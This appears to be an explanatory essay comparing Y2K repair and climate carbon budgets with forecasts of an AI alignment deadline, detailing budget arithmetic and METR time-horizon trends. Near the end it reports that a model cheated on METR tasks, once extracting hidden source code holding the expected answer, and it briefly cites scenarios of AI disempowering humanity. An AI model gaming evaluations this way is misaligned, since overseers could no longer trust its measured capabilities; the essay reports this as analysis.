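# Y2K repair and climate carbon budgets as precedents for the AI alignment deadline

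## The alignment race and the two problems it is compared with

Alignment is the task of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, even when the system is more capable than they are. Many people who worry about AI describe this task as a race in which researchers must solve alignment before AI becomes dangerously capable. In this race framing, the capability deadline is the date when AI systems become capable enough that nobody could undo a serious alignment failure.

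Y2K and climate change also came with deadlines. Y2K, the Year 2000 problem, was a fault in software that stored years as two digits and so could not tell 2000 from 1900. Programmers had until 1 January 2000 to repair it. Climate scientists estimate how much more carbon dioxide (CO2) people can emit before the planet warms past a given limit, and campaigners often restate that amount as a number of years left. The Y2K date passed without the disaster that some had predicted, while the climate problem is still open. People cite both in disputes about AI, often to argue that the alarm is justified or overblown.

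### The race framing as an argument

Joe Carlsmith, in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, gives a compact version of the case. He works at the AI company Anthropic but writes the essay in his own name. Set out as premises, his reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. In some realistic scenarios, developers who carry on at full speed will build AI systems that kill or disempower the whole human species.
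2. Learning to make AI systems safe takes time.
3. AI development goes in stages, and at each stage developers must learn enough to make the next stage's systems safe.
4. Competition may leave them less time than that, unless someone restrains development.
5. If the time is too short at any stage, humanity does not get another try.

It follows that in those scenarios people have to speed up the safety work, slow down the growth of capability, or do both.

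In Carlsmith's version of the third premise, alignment has a series of deadlines, one for each new generation of systems, rather than the single deadline people usually picture. Meeting the first does not remove the need to meet the second, so "solving alignment in time" means staying ahead at every stage.

Most of the disagreement is over the first premise, which Carlsmith does not defend in this essay. He assumes that loss of control is worth taking seriously and asks what follows. He is addressing readers who accept the danger but still oppose any slowing. In the scenarios where survival requires restraint, he argues, their plan amounts to dying. One objection to the second premise is that AI systems might soon do the alignment research themselves. Carlsmith thinks this would help a great deal, because human researchers are too few and too slow, but the AI researchers would also need time.

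### Time needed and time left

The premises rest on a comparison of two uncertain quantities, the time N that the alignment work still needs and the time L left before the capability deadline. The race is lost if N is greater than L, so we need to estimate the probability of that. A short L proves little by itself. Someone who expects dangerous AI in three years can be calm if she thinks the work needs one, but she would have reason to worry even with twenty years left if she thought it needed forty.

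Forecasts of N are rare, unlike forecasts of L. In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, offered both, though only for one part of the work: interpretability, the study of what goes on inside an AI model. He said he would bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems, even in very advanced AI, within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. On those dates, the diagnostic tool would arrive three to nine years late.

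The gap depends heavily on the date chosen for L, which alone can determine whether the work finishes late or with years to spare. The years 2026 and 2027 were the early end of Amodei's range. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* quotes him in early 2025 as saying that such systems would almost certainly come no later than 2030. If the deadline is 2030, the fastest version of his interpretability forecast would barely finish in time. The same essay contrasts his view with that of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research organisation Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. If that were the deadline, even the slow version would finish ten years early. The two men are forecasting different milestones, though, and neither is quite the capability deadline.

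N is a problem too, because Amodei's five to ten years covers only mature interpretability, which he compares to a medical scan that a doctor uses alongside treatment. He gives no figure for the treatment, so alignment as a whole could take much longer. It could also take less time, if developers find ways to make models safe without understanding them so fully. Amodei also denies that the race is all-or-nothing, because each advance in interpretability improves the odds. A team that has done most of the work by the deadline is therefore better off than one that has done little, even if both are late.

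Both quantities can change. A question posted on the forum LessWrong in 2020, *What are the relative speeds of AI capabilities and AI safety?*, lists conditions that would help safety research finish first: having more or better researchers, needing fewer or easier discoveries, or gaining more from capability research than it contributes in return. As for L, Amodei hoped in 2025 that export controls on chips would give democracies a lead of one or two years, and that they could use some of it to let interpretability catch up. That would not close a three-year gap, but it would matter a lot if powerful AI arrived closer to 2030.

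By 2026 the proposals had become more direct. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that society may need "the option to buy time", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools to do so. Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for alignment. In November he outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), including limits on how fast AI systems may improve themselves.

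Amodei's September essay complicates subtracting one quantity from the other. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of strong ones. He likens it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, researchers cannot start on part of N until capable models exist, by which time L is short. The same applies to Carlsmith's automated researchers, because the progress that supplies their labour also brings the deadline closer. A year gained late may therefore be worth more than one gained early. Amodei runs a company that builds these models, so he has an interest in the view that it was right to build them up to now, but that interest has no bearing on whether his point about weak models is correct.

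### The two-digit year

The Y2K fault arose in programs that kept only the last two digits of each year. In 1999, such a program would calculate the age of a person born in 1950 as 99 minus 50 and correctly get 49. In 2000, it would calculate 00 minus 50 and get minus 50.

The historian Zachary Loeb, whose *New Initials, Old Issues* (2026) is the source of this example, writes that the program might then carry on if the date did not matter much, accept the absurd number and fill a database with errors, or fail altogether. The outcome depended on the system and was next to impossible to predict. In *Y2K: The Problem That Was Real* (2026), a former programmer at British Columbia's health ministry who writes as ephektikoi considers the silent errors worse than the crashes, because staff notice a crash within minutes, whereas wrong answers can pile up for weeks as denied claims and bad payments.

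Programmers in the 1960s stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive, and few of them expected their programs to be running decades later. By the time memory became cheap, the practice had official backing. Loeb recounts that a US federal standard of 1968 and a national standard of 1971 both allowed two-digit years for exchanging data, with notes on when to use four. The computer scientist Robert Bemer urged "extreme caution" about the practice in 1971, and in 1979 he wrote that programs might fail in the year 2000. Around 1983, ephektikoi could see that the dates in his own part of the ministry's claims system would not survive the century, but management chose not to worry about it.

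For more than a quarter of a century, people knew what the fault was and when it would take effect, and a programmer could have repaired it by widening the date field. N was far smaller than L for most of that period. Y2K became a race because organisations put the work off, whereas the alignment race, as its proponents describe it, arises because researchers do not yet know how to do the work.

### Carbon budgets

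A remaining carbon budget is the amount of CO2 that people can still emit with a stated chance of keeping warming below a stated limit. Warming rises roughly in line with the total CO2 that people have ever emitted, so each temperature limit corresponds to a total. Dividing the remaining budget by a year's emissions gives the number of years left. A budget of 400 billion tonnes, for example, lasts ten years if the world emits 40 billion tonnes a year. The number of years is easy to put in a headline, but public messages tend to leave out the stated chance and the assumption that emissions stay level. The best-known message of this kind, that the world had "12 years", spread after a United Nations climate report in 2018. If the world halved its emissions tomorrow, the ten years would become twenty. The capability deadline is closer to a carbon budget than to Y2K in this respect, because developers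 could also postpone it by going more slowly.

### Who has made the comparison

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post by a specialist in software maintenance, makes the most hopeful use of Y2K. It builds on an account by Martyn Thomas, who led teams of Y2K consultants and later became a professor of software engineering. The post argues that Y2K was a real danger that the world coordinated to prevent, with help from the International Y2K Cooperation Center, and that the 2020 response to COVID failed at the same kind of task. It therefore recommends that people who fear a race to build human-level AI treat Y2K as an example to follow.

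The post suggests several reasons for the success of Y2K repair. Specialists could do most of the work, whereas the COVID response needed everybody to take part. The fault, unlike the virus, did not produce new variants if work on it stopped, and the work had a definite end. Organisations could also find out in advance what would happen to them by changing the date on their systems. In 1997, Chrysler set the clocks at an assembly plant to 31 December 1999, and the security system stopped letting anyone in or out. One commenter thought this ability to test must have been the decisive factor.

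Most of these reasons are missing in the case of AI, so the post is a weaker precedent than its title implies. Companies keep releasing new models, and each one needs aligning again. The capability deadline has no agreed date, and nobody can test next year's model by setting a clock forward. Y2K does support a more modest claim, that governments and rival firms can carry out a very large technical repair when they understand the fault. *10 ways the AI Apocalypse Is Not Like Y2K* (Bryan, 2026), a short list on a personal blog, makes several of the same objections and adds that nobody wanted the date fault, whereas millions of people are making AI more powerful on purpose.

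Loeb instead uses Y2K to examine dependence on computers, because he says we cannot learn from it whether AI will end the world. By the 1990s computers ran in the background of the power grid, the banks and the telephone network, so people who never touched one still relied on their builders' choices. He asks which of today's dull technical standards, adopted to save money, will cause trouble in thirty years as AI becomes part of the same infrastructure. This is a good question, but it is about how organisations install AI, and answering it would not show whether the race framing is right.

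Other writers use Y2K to criticise the tone of the AI debate. ITWeb's *We need AI governance, not superintelligence hype* argues that apocalyptic predictions made a repairable engineering problem look beyond human control, and that dramatic talk about AI does the same. Mint's opinion piece *AI is the Y2K crisis, only this time it's real* makes nearly the opposite argument. It says that because 2000 turned out all right, people did nothing to counter the harm that computers did afterwards, and that they are now accepting AI just as passively.

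Far fewer writers seem to compare AI deadlines with climate deadlines, and those who do rarely examine how either deadline works. Some list both among predicted catastrophes. Dossier's newsletter article *The Same Prophets Who Sold You Climate Doom* treats AI fears as the latest product of people whose earlier predicted dates passed. A gentler LessWrong post, *Consider chilling out in 2028*, recalls overpopulation, Y2K and climate change, and suggests that worried readers pause and reconsider in 2028. A poor record is a reason to distrust a forecaster, but it cannot show that a particular forecast is wrong. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026), which includes a similar list, concedes that each prediction has its own reasoning and needs separate evaluation.

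Other sources compare the policy tools, not the deadlines. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) likens carbon permits to permits for computing power, but warns that computing power is not itself a harm. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Carbon Budgets & Large-Scale Allocation* discusses how to share out a budget of AI risk as countries might share out emissions. People now give "time left" warnings about AI too. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton warned in the autumn of 2026 that Congress had "maybe a year" to act.

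### What the comparison turns on

Whether either precedent bears on the race framing depends on seven questions:

- What sets the date? The calendar did so for Y2K. For a carbon budget it is physics together with the rate of emissions, and for AI it is a forecast on which informed people differ by decades.
- Does anyone know what the work consists of, or is finding out most of the work?
- Can people count progress, so that they learn before the date whether they will be late?
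- What does a missed date do? It might cause a sudden breakdown, a somewhat worse outcome, or a loss that nobody can reverse.
- How do people announce the deadline, and does a countdown make their audience act or stop listening?
- Who has reason to do the work? A bank that repaired its software protected itself, but an AI company that slows down may mostly be protecting others.
- How could anyone recognise success? A quiet New Year's Day in 2000 is what one would expect if the repairs had worked, and also if the danger had been small. This is the prevention paradox: successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed.

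## How a carbon budget becomes a number of years

Climate scientists publish the whole calculation behind their carbon budgets, so anyone can check what determines when a budget runs out. It is easy to divide the budget by a year's emissions to get the number of years left, and nearly all of the difficulty is in estimating the budget. A similar countdown for AI would need a known limit, a way to measure how far away it is, and a reason to expect steady progress toward it.

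### Why warming follows total emissions

Warming is nearly proportional to total CO2 emissions. Climate scientists call the ratio between them the transient climate response to cumulative emissions, or TCRE, and the usual central estimate is 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2. People now emit about 42 billion tonnes a year, which adds almost 0.02°C of warming.

Warming rises in a nearly straight line with total CO2 emissions because several effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne of CO2 in the air traps a little less heat than the one before, because the gas already there absorbs much of the same radiation. But oceans and plants take up a smaller share of CO2 as the total grows, so more of each later tonne stays in the air. Two effects also roughly cancel once people stop emitting. The ocean keeps absorbing CO2, which cools the surface, but as the ocean warms, it draws less heat from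 the surface, which has a warming effect.

A tonne of CO2 therefore adds about the same warming whether a power station emitted it in 1950 or emits it in 2030. *Estimating and tracking the remaining carbon budget for stringent climate targets* (Rogelj, Forster and colleagues, 2019) reports that warming stays proportional to total emissions up to about 7,300 billion tonnes, and probably further. People had emitted around 2,500 billion tonnes by 2022, according to *What the tiny remaining 1.5C carbon budget means for climate policy* (Forster, Rosen and colleagues, 2022). Total emissions would still be well inside that range when warming reached 1.5°C or 2°C, the limits that governments discuss.

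Scientists are less sure how steep the line is. Matthews, Tokarska and colleagues estimate a median TCRE of 0.44°C in *An integrated approach to quantifying uncertainties in the remaining carbon budget*, very close to the usual figure. But *Quantifying non-CO2 contributions to remaining carbon budgets* gives a 90% confidence interval of 0.26°C to 0.78°C, with the upper bound three times the lower.

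### The formula

By 2019, researchers had published so many different budgets for the same temperature limit that some of the early enthusiasm for the idea had worn off. Rogelj and colleagues thought that most of the confusion was avoidable if everyone set out the same terms. Their formula, in words, is:

**Remaining budget = (limit − past warming − non-CO2 warming − delayed warming) ÷ TCRE − feedbacks**

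- *Past warming* is the warming that people have caused since pre-industrial times, for which scientists usually take the years 1850 to 1900.
- *Non-CO2 warming* is the further warming to expect from everything other than CO2, such as methane, nitrous oxide and changes in air pollution, up to the time when CO2 emissions reach net zero.
- *Delayed warming* is any CO2 warming that arrives after people stop emitting. Its technical name is the zero emissions commitment. It could be positive or negative, and the standard budgets take it as zero.
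- *Feedbacks* are the effects that warming itself sets off, such as the release of CO2 from thawing permafrost, where the estimate of TCRE does not already include them.

The part in brackets is the warming that remains available for future CO2, in degrees. Dividing it by TCRE converts degrees into tonnes.

### From tonnes to years

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, used this method in its Sixth Assessment Report of 2021. It estimated that past warming averaged 1.07°C in 2010–2019, which left 0.43°C before the 1.5°C limit. Subtracting about 0.1°C for the non-CO2 share and nothing for delayed warming leaves 0.33°C. At 0.45°C for each 1,000 billion tonnes, that is about 730 billion tonnes.

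This amount is counted from the middle of the decade, because the figure for past warming is a ten-year average. People emitted roughly 200 billion tonnes in the second half of that decade, and feedbacks reduce the budget by about another 10 billion. That leaves about 520 billion tonnes, close to the 500 billion that the IPCC published as the budget from the start of 2020 for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. At 40 billion tonnes a year, 500 billion lasts twelve and a half years, until the middle of 2032.

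*Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (2026), by a large team under the climate scientist Piers Forster, repeated the calculation with newer data. It put past warming at 1.24°C on average for 2016–2025 and allowed 0.10°C for the non-CO2 share. The remaining 0.16°C corresponds to about 360 billion tonnes from the middle of that decade. Subtracting 213 billion tonnes for emissions since then and 7 billion for feedbacks leaves about 140 billion. The published figure, rounded to the nearest 10 billion, is 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026. At 42 billion tonnes a year, that lasts a little over three years, until early 2029. This is more than three years sooner than in the IPCC's estimate, although emissions have hardly changed.

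### How far the answer moves

Both dates are for an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. Better odds require a smaller budget, because they must allow for the climate responding more strongly to CO2. The table shows the budgets that Forster's team estimated were left at the start of 2026 and converts them into years at 42 billion tonnes a year.

| Chance of staying below the limit | Budget for 1.5°C (billion tonnes) | Years | Budget for 2°C (billion tonnes) | Years |
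|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 480 | 11.4 | 2,300 | 55 |
| 17% | 340 | 8.1 | 1,800 | 43 |
| 33% | 210 | 5.0 | 1,310 | 31 |
| 50% | 130 | 3.1 | 1,050 | 25 |
| 67% | 80 | 1.9 | 860 | 20 |
| 83% | 30 | 0.7 | 690 | 16 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 | 600 | 14 |

The "years left" for 1.5°C can mean eleven years or three months, depending on how much risk someone accepts. At current emissions, the budget for an 83% chance of staying below 1.5°C runs out around September 2026. The spread is much narrower for 2°C, where the largest budget is less than four times the smallest.

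These percentages allow only for uncertainty about TCRE. When the team also included uncertainty about delayed warming, other pollutants and feedbacks, some budgets for a high chance of staying below a low warming limit became negative, meaning the world has already emitted too much to have that chance.

Past warming is another large source of doubt. At a TCRE of 0.45°C, a tenth of a degree corresponds to about 220 billion tonnes, or more than five years of emissions. Forster's team gives 1.24°C as its best estimate for the last decade, with a likely range of 1.0°C to 1.5°C. At current emission rates and with the other inputs unchanged, the world has about sixteen years left if the figure is 1.0°C, but exceeded the budget more than ten years ago if it is 1.5°C. This test is crude because the inputs are not independent, but it shows that an estimate of three or four years is very uncertain.

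Deciding what to measure is part of the difficulty. The Paris Agreement, the 2015 treaty that set the 1.5°C and 2°C goals, does not specify the pre-industrial period or how to average the planet's temperature. Rogelj and colleagues cite research finding that the choice of temperature measure alone changes the estimate of warming by around 10%. That can change the budget by more than 400 billion tonnes, about ten years of emissions.

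Unlike the other terms, the non-CO2 term depends on what people decide to do. Forster's team assumes that methane emissions fall by about half between 2020 and 2050, nitrous oxide by about a fifth and sulphur dioxide by about four-fifths. Sulphur dioxide forms particles that cool the planet, so cutting it exposes warming that the particles had masked. Depending on these reductions, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller, which is nearly five years of emissions either way. The central estimate for the whole budget is three years.

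Methane cuts are easy to count twice. Scientists already assume strong cuts when they estimate the remaining carbon budget, so a government that keeps a promise to cut methane does not add to the budget, as Forster and colleagues pointed out in 2022. If governments break such promises, the budget shrinks.

All of these effects look large because the remaining 1.5°C budget is now so small. People have already emitted about 95% of a total of more than 2,600 billion tonnes, so a 5% error in the total would be as big as the whole remainder. *Assessing the size and uncertainty of remaining carbon budgets*, by Lamboll, Nicholls and colleagues, also notes that minor changes in the calculation lead to large relative adjustments. The uncertainty in tonnes was already there when the budget was several times larger, but it mattered less to the number of years.

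### What people used up and what scientists re-estimated

A budget can shrink because people emit CO2 or because scientists change the estimate, and a countdown clock shows both in the same way. The next table separates these two causes for the budget that gives an even chance of staying below 1.5°C. One series comes from the IPCC and the researchers who update its figures. The other comes from the Global Carbon Project, an international group that publishes a yearly account of emissions called the Global Carbon Budget. All amounts are in billions of tonnes of CO2. The last two columns are approximate, so the steps do not add up exactly.

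| Estimate | Counted from the start of | Budget | Compared with | Emitted in between | Re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC special report, 2018 | 2018 | 770 | – | – | – |
| IPCC Sixth Assessment Report, 2021 | 2020 | 500 | IPCC, 2018 | −80 | −190 |
| Forster and colleagues, 2022 | 2023 | 260 | IPCC, 2021 | −120 | −120 |
| Indicators, 2025 edition | 2025 | 130 | Forster and colleagues, 2022 | −80 | −50 |
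| Indicators, 2026 edition | 2026 | 130 | Indicators, 2025 edition | −40 | +40 |
| Global Carbon Budget 2022 | 2023 | 380 | IPCC, 2021 | −120 | 0 |
| Global Carbon Budget 2025 | 2026 | 170 | Global Carbon Budget 2022 | −130 | −80 |
| Global Carbon Budget 2026 | 2027 (assumed) | 150 | Global Carbon Budget 2025 | −40 | +20 |

Between 2018 and 2021, revised estimates reduced the budget more than emissions did. One likely reason is that scientists raised their estimate of past warming. In 2018, the IPCC estimated that warming had reached 1.0°C in 2017, while the current methods of Forster's team give 1.12°C for that year. An increase of that size lowers the budget by more than 200 billion tonnes, though other parts of the calculation changed too. In 2018, by contrast, the IPCC had revised its budget upward.

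In 2022, two budgets for the same starting date differed by 120 billion tonnes. The Global Carbon Project took the IPCC's 500 billion, subtracted three years of emissions and got 380 billion, or nine years. Forster and colleagues used newer models and scenarios and got 260 billion, or six and a half. The main reason for the difference was that recent data had raised the estimate of how much warming would appear as air pollution fell.

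The budget fell by about 370 billion tonnes between the IPCC's 2021 figure and the start of 2026. Forster's team attributes about 250 billion of this, or two-thirds, to emissions. The rest came from scientists revising their estimate of the budget. The new treatment of air pollution removed around 100 billion, a newer set of scenarios removed about 10 billion, and higher recent warming accounts for a few tens of billions more.

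The central estimate of the remaining budget was 130 billion tonnes both before and after 2025, even though people emitted about 42 billion tonnes that year. Climate Change Tracker's *Current Remaining Carbon Budget and Trajectory* (2026) explains that human-caused warming had risen by less than scientists expected, which largely offset the year's emissions. This was partly because a new version of one temperature record slightly lowered the estimate of past warming. Lowering that estimate by two-hundredths of a degree is enough to offset a year of emissions.

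The Global Carbon Project may have made a similar adjustment. Its 2025 edition put the remaining budget at 170 billion tonnes from January 2026. *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026*, published in November 2026, puts it at 150 billion tonnes, or less than four years of emissions. If that figure counts from the following January, as the previous one did, the budget fell by only 20 billion tonnes in a year when people emitted about 43 billion.

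The annual emissions figure used to divide the budget also changes. The new edition raises its estimates of past fossil emissions by about 0.3 billion tonnes a year, largely because new research found that cement reabsorbs less CO2 than scientists had thought, according to Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026). This correction is less than 1% of annual emissions, which is tiny compared with the others.

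The 2025 and 2026 estimates differ by tens of billions of tonnes, but all of them put the end of the 1.5°C budget within a few years. Someone who compares the figure from year to year can still mistake a revised temperature record for progress in cutting emissions, or a better model of air pollution for a sudden failure of policy.

### Two routes to "12 years"

The "12 years" message came from the IPCC's special report of October 2018, and there are at least two ways to get the number from it.

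One uses the carbon budget. *World Is on Track to Exceed its "Carbon Budget" in 12 Years*, an article by the research organisation World Resources Institute (WRI), starts from the report's budget of 570 billion tonnes for a 67% chance of staying below 1.5°C. WRI says that if emissions stayed level, the budget would run out in 2030, twelve years after the report came out. That is slightly early, because at 42 billion tonnes a year, 570 billion would last about thirteen and a half years from the start of 2018, into 2031.

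The choice of a 67% chance matters more than the rounding. For a 50% chance, the budget was 770 billion tonnes, which would have lasted eighteen years, until 2036. According to WRI, the IPCC put the uncertainty at 250 billion tonnes in either direction for past warming and 400 billion for other parts of the calculation, and estimated that the date by which the world had to reach net zero could shift by fifteen to twenty years.

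The other route extrapolates from the rate of warming instead of using a budget. The IPCC estimated that warming would reach 1.5°C between 2030 and 2052 if it continued at its current rate. *Threshold, budget and deadline* (Asayama, 2021) restates this as 12 to 34 years from 2018. The central values give a date of about 2042, because warming stood at about 1.0°C in 2017 and was rising by about 0.2°C a decade, so the remaining half degree would take 25 years.

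The two routes agree on 2030 because the first uses a cautious chance of success and the second uses the early end of a range. With middle values, they would have given about eighteen and twenty-four years. Asayama mentions another reason people fixed on 2030. The same report concluded that global CO2 emissions had to fall by about 45% from their 2010 level by then, on the way to net zero around 2050. Many readers took this milestone as a final deadline.

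The date has held up better than its origins would suggest. Forster's team estimated that human-caused warming had reached 1.37°C in 2025 and was rising by 0.27°C a decade. At that pace, warming reaches 1.5°C around 2030, so the early end of the 2018 range is now close to the central estimate. This does not show that twelve years was the best reading of the evidence in 2018, because scientists have since raised their estimates of both past warming and its rate.

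The budget runs out slightly earlier, in 2029. Forster's team does not expect the two dates to match exactly, because past CO2 emissions may cause some delayed warming and other pollutants will continue to warm or cool the planet. The claim that the world has "three years" therefore refers to when the budget runs out, and the temperature may take longer to reach the limit.

### Slowing, stopping and reversing the countdown

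In 2018, WRI expected emissions to rise and called the assumption that they would stay level overly optimistic, but the assumption proved nearly right. Total CO2 emissions grew by an average of only 0.3% a year over the decade to 2025, according to the Global Carbon Project. It projects a record 43.3 billion tonnes for 2026, because more peat fires and forest damage in south-east Asia outweigh a small fall in fossil fuel emissions.

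If emissions instead fell in a straight line to zero, the average rate would be half the starting rate, so the same budget would last twice as long. With 500 billion tonnes left in 2020 and emissions of 40 billion a year, the world could have taken 25 years to reach net zero. By the start of 2026, the remaining budget was 130 billion tonnes, which left just over six years.

The necessary cuts have grown accordingly. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* estimates that emissions would have to fall by about 6 billion tonnes each year to stop warming at around 1.5°C. In 2022, Forster and colleagues calculated that a steady fall to zero by 2050 would take cuts of 1.4 billion tonnes a year, which they compared to the drop during the COVID lockdowns of 2020. The annual cut now needed is more than four times as large.

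Forster and colleagues estimated that fossil-fuel infrastructure already built or planned would emit about 780 billion tonnes of CO2 from 2020 onwards, more than the whole budget at the time for an even chance of limiting warming to 1.5°C. To stay within that budget, owners would have had to close some power stations and factories early, cancel others or capture their CO2.

The countdown stops when CO2 emissions reach net zero, meaning that people remove as much CO2 from the air as they emit. Warming from CO2 then roughly levels off but does not go away, so a world that reaches net zero at 1.7°C stays at about 1.7°C.

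To restore some of the carbon budget, people would have to remove more CO2 than they emit and store it permanently. They already remove some by planting trees. The Global Carbon Project finds that new and restored forests offset about half of the emissions from permanent deforestation. Newer removal methods are at a much earlier stage, and in a year they offset less than thirty minutes of the world's fossil emissions.

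The possibility of removing carbon dioxide from the air leads to a second definition of a carbon budget. In the figures above, the budget is the amount that people can emit without the temperature ever passing the limit. The second definition allows the temperature to pass the limit for a time, which climate scientists call overshoot, as long as it later falls back below the limit. The budget then applies to emissions minus removals up to the date of the return. In principle, people could exceed the budget in the 2030s and remove the excess later in the century.

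This second definition has become more important as the first budget has run down. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme called a temporary breach of 1.5°C "inevitable". The practical question is increasingly how far and for how long the world will exceed that limit, and what damage that will do.

By the same arithmetic, overspending the budget by 420 billion tonnes, or ten years of current emissions, would add roughly 0.19°C of warming from CO2. Reversing that warming would require removing about 420 billion tonnes, assuming that removing a tonne cools the planet as much as emitting a tonne warms it. Forster's team considers that assumption reasonable for a small overspend, but some model studies find that it holds less well for a large one. After a large overspend, people might therefore remove every excess tonne and still not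 get back to 1.5°C.

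## How the date for dangerous AI capability is estimated, and why it moves

Nobody has published a calculation for AI like the one behind a carbon budget. Forecasters usually start from tests of what AI models can do and extend the trend in the results to a level of ability they think would be dangerous. Many rely on results from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks it can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long those tasks take a skilled human.

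### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. For most tasks, METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, times them, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an AI model six times. Models fail more often on tasks that take people longer, and METR fits a curve to the results:

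**Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)**

Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task, *h* is the model's 50% time horizon, and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of success. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is always shorter. If β is 1, a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours has an 80% horizon of 4 hours.

The horizon measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a person, and models usually finish several times faster. The people METR times are new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new hire or a freelancer two hours. Somebody who knew the project might need much less. The 50% in a 50% horizon is an average across tasks, not the chance of success on each one. On tasks close to its horizon of a little over two hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at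 another third and had mixed results on the rest.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR (2026) repeated the calculation in January 2026 with a larger set of tasks. The doubling time was 196 days for the trend since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024.

### From a doubling time to a date

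If the horizon keeps doubling at a steady rate, the conversion to a date is simple:

**Days until the target = doubling time × log₂(target horizon ÷ current horizon)**

In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, and estimated its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. From 16 hours, a working month of about 167 hours is 10.4 times as long, or about 3.4 doublings away, and a working year of 2,000 hours is about seven doublings away. The table counts from mid-March 2026.

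| Doubling time | Trend since | One-month tasks | One-year tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 2024 | 300 days (January 2027) | 620 days (November 2027) |
| 131 days | 2023 | 440 days (about June 2027) | 910 days (September 2028) |
| 196 days | 2019 | 665 days (January 2028) | 1,365 days (December 2029) |

The dates span almost three years, although every row starts from the same model and the same score. The choice of target affects the date as much as the choice of trend, and nobody has shown that people could no longer undo an alignment failure once AI can complete month-long tasks, or even year-long ones.

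The starting value of 16 hours is also uncertain. It is a lower bound, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. If the true figure was 32 hours, every date in the table moves earlier by one doubling time, which is 3 to 6.5 months.

A steady doubling time is also an assumption. A LessWrong post, *METR time horizons now 10x year*, predicts that the fast trend will slow in 2026 or 2027 because reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, will by then take up a sizeable share of computing budgets. Others expect each doubling to take less time than the one before. If each took 10% less, starting from 131 days, the horizon would become infinite after 1,310 days, or about three and a half years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) say in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that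 people disagree strongly about this and that the assumption chosen can lead to vastly different predictions.

### How solid the measurements are

METR's January revision moved the estimated date, much as re-estimates shrink or enlarge carbon budgets. It raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228, which changed the scores of existing models. GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while the horizon of one early version of GPT-4 fell by more than half. Horizons mostly fell for older models and rose for newer ones, so the doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 days to 131. The shorter doubling time alone brings the date for the one-month target forward by nearly four months.

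The longest tasks matter most for a forecast, and METR knows least about them. It had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks it expected to take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5, the confidence interval ran from 170 to 729 minutes. That is a gap of about two doublings, or six months on the fast trend and more than a year on the slow one.

Cheating by models has made some recent results hard to use. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same set-up. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored cheating.

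METR has since tried to raise the limit of what its tests can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November 2026, presents an update of these tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, the update adds far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The models did worse at judgment. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful.

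This weakness matters because choosing what to investigate is a large part of research. Developers can train a model on coding and mathematics by checking its answers automatically, but they have no such check for a good research direction. Progress on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore run well ahead of progress on other work. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had already looked beyond software, to areas including self-driving and general computer use, and found similar exponential trends at very different levels.

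### Test scores and real work

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam argues that test horizons greatly exaggerate what AI can do inside AI companies. From the companies' published figures, he estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI estimate already includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible tasks. Benchmark scores imply horizons 33 times longer for OpenAI and 41 times longer for Google.

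A factor of 33 is about five doublings. At 131 days each, they would delay any date by about 22 months if the horizon on real work grows as fast as the horizon on tests. Naam thinks the horizon on real work grows more slowly. Naam also thinks OpenAI's 80% horizon fell further behind the forecasts between June and October 2026.

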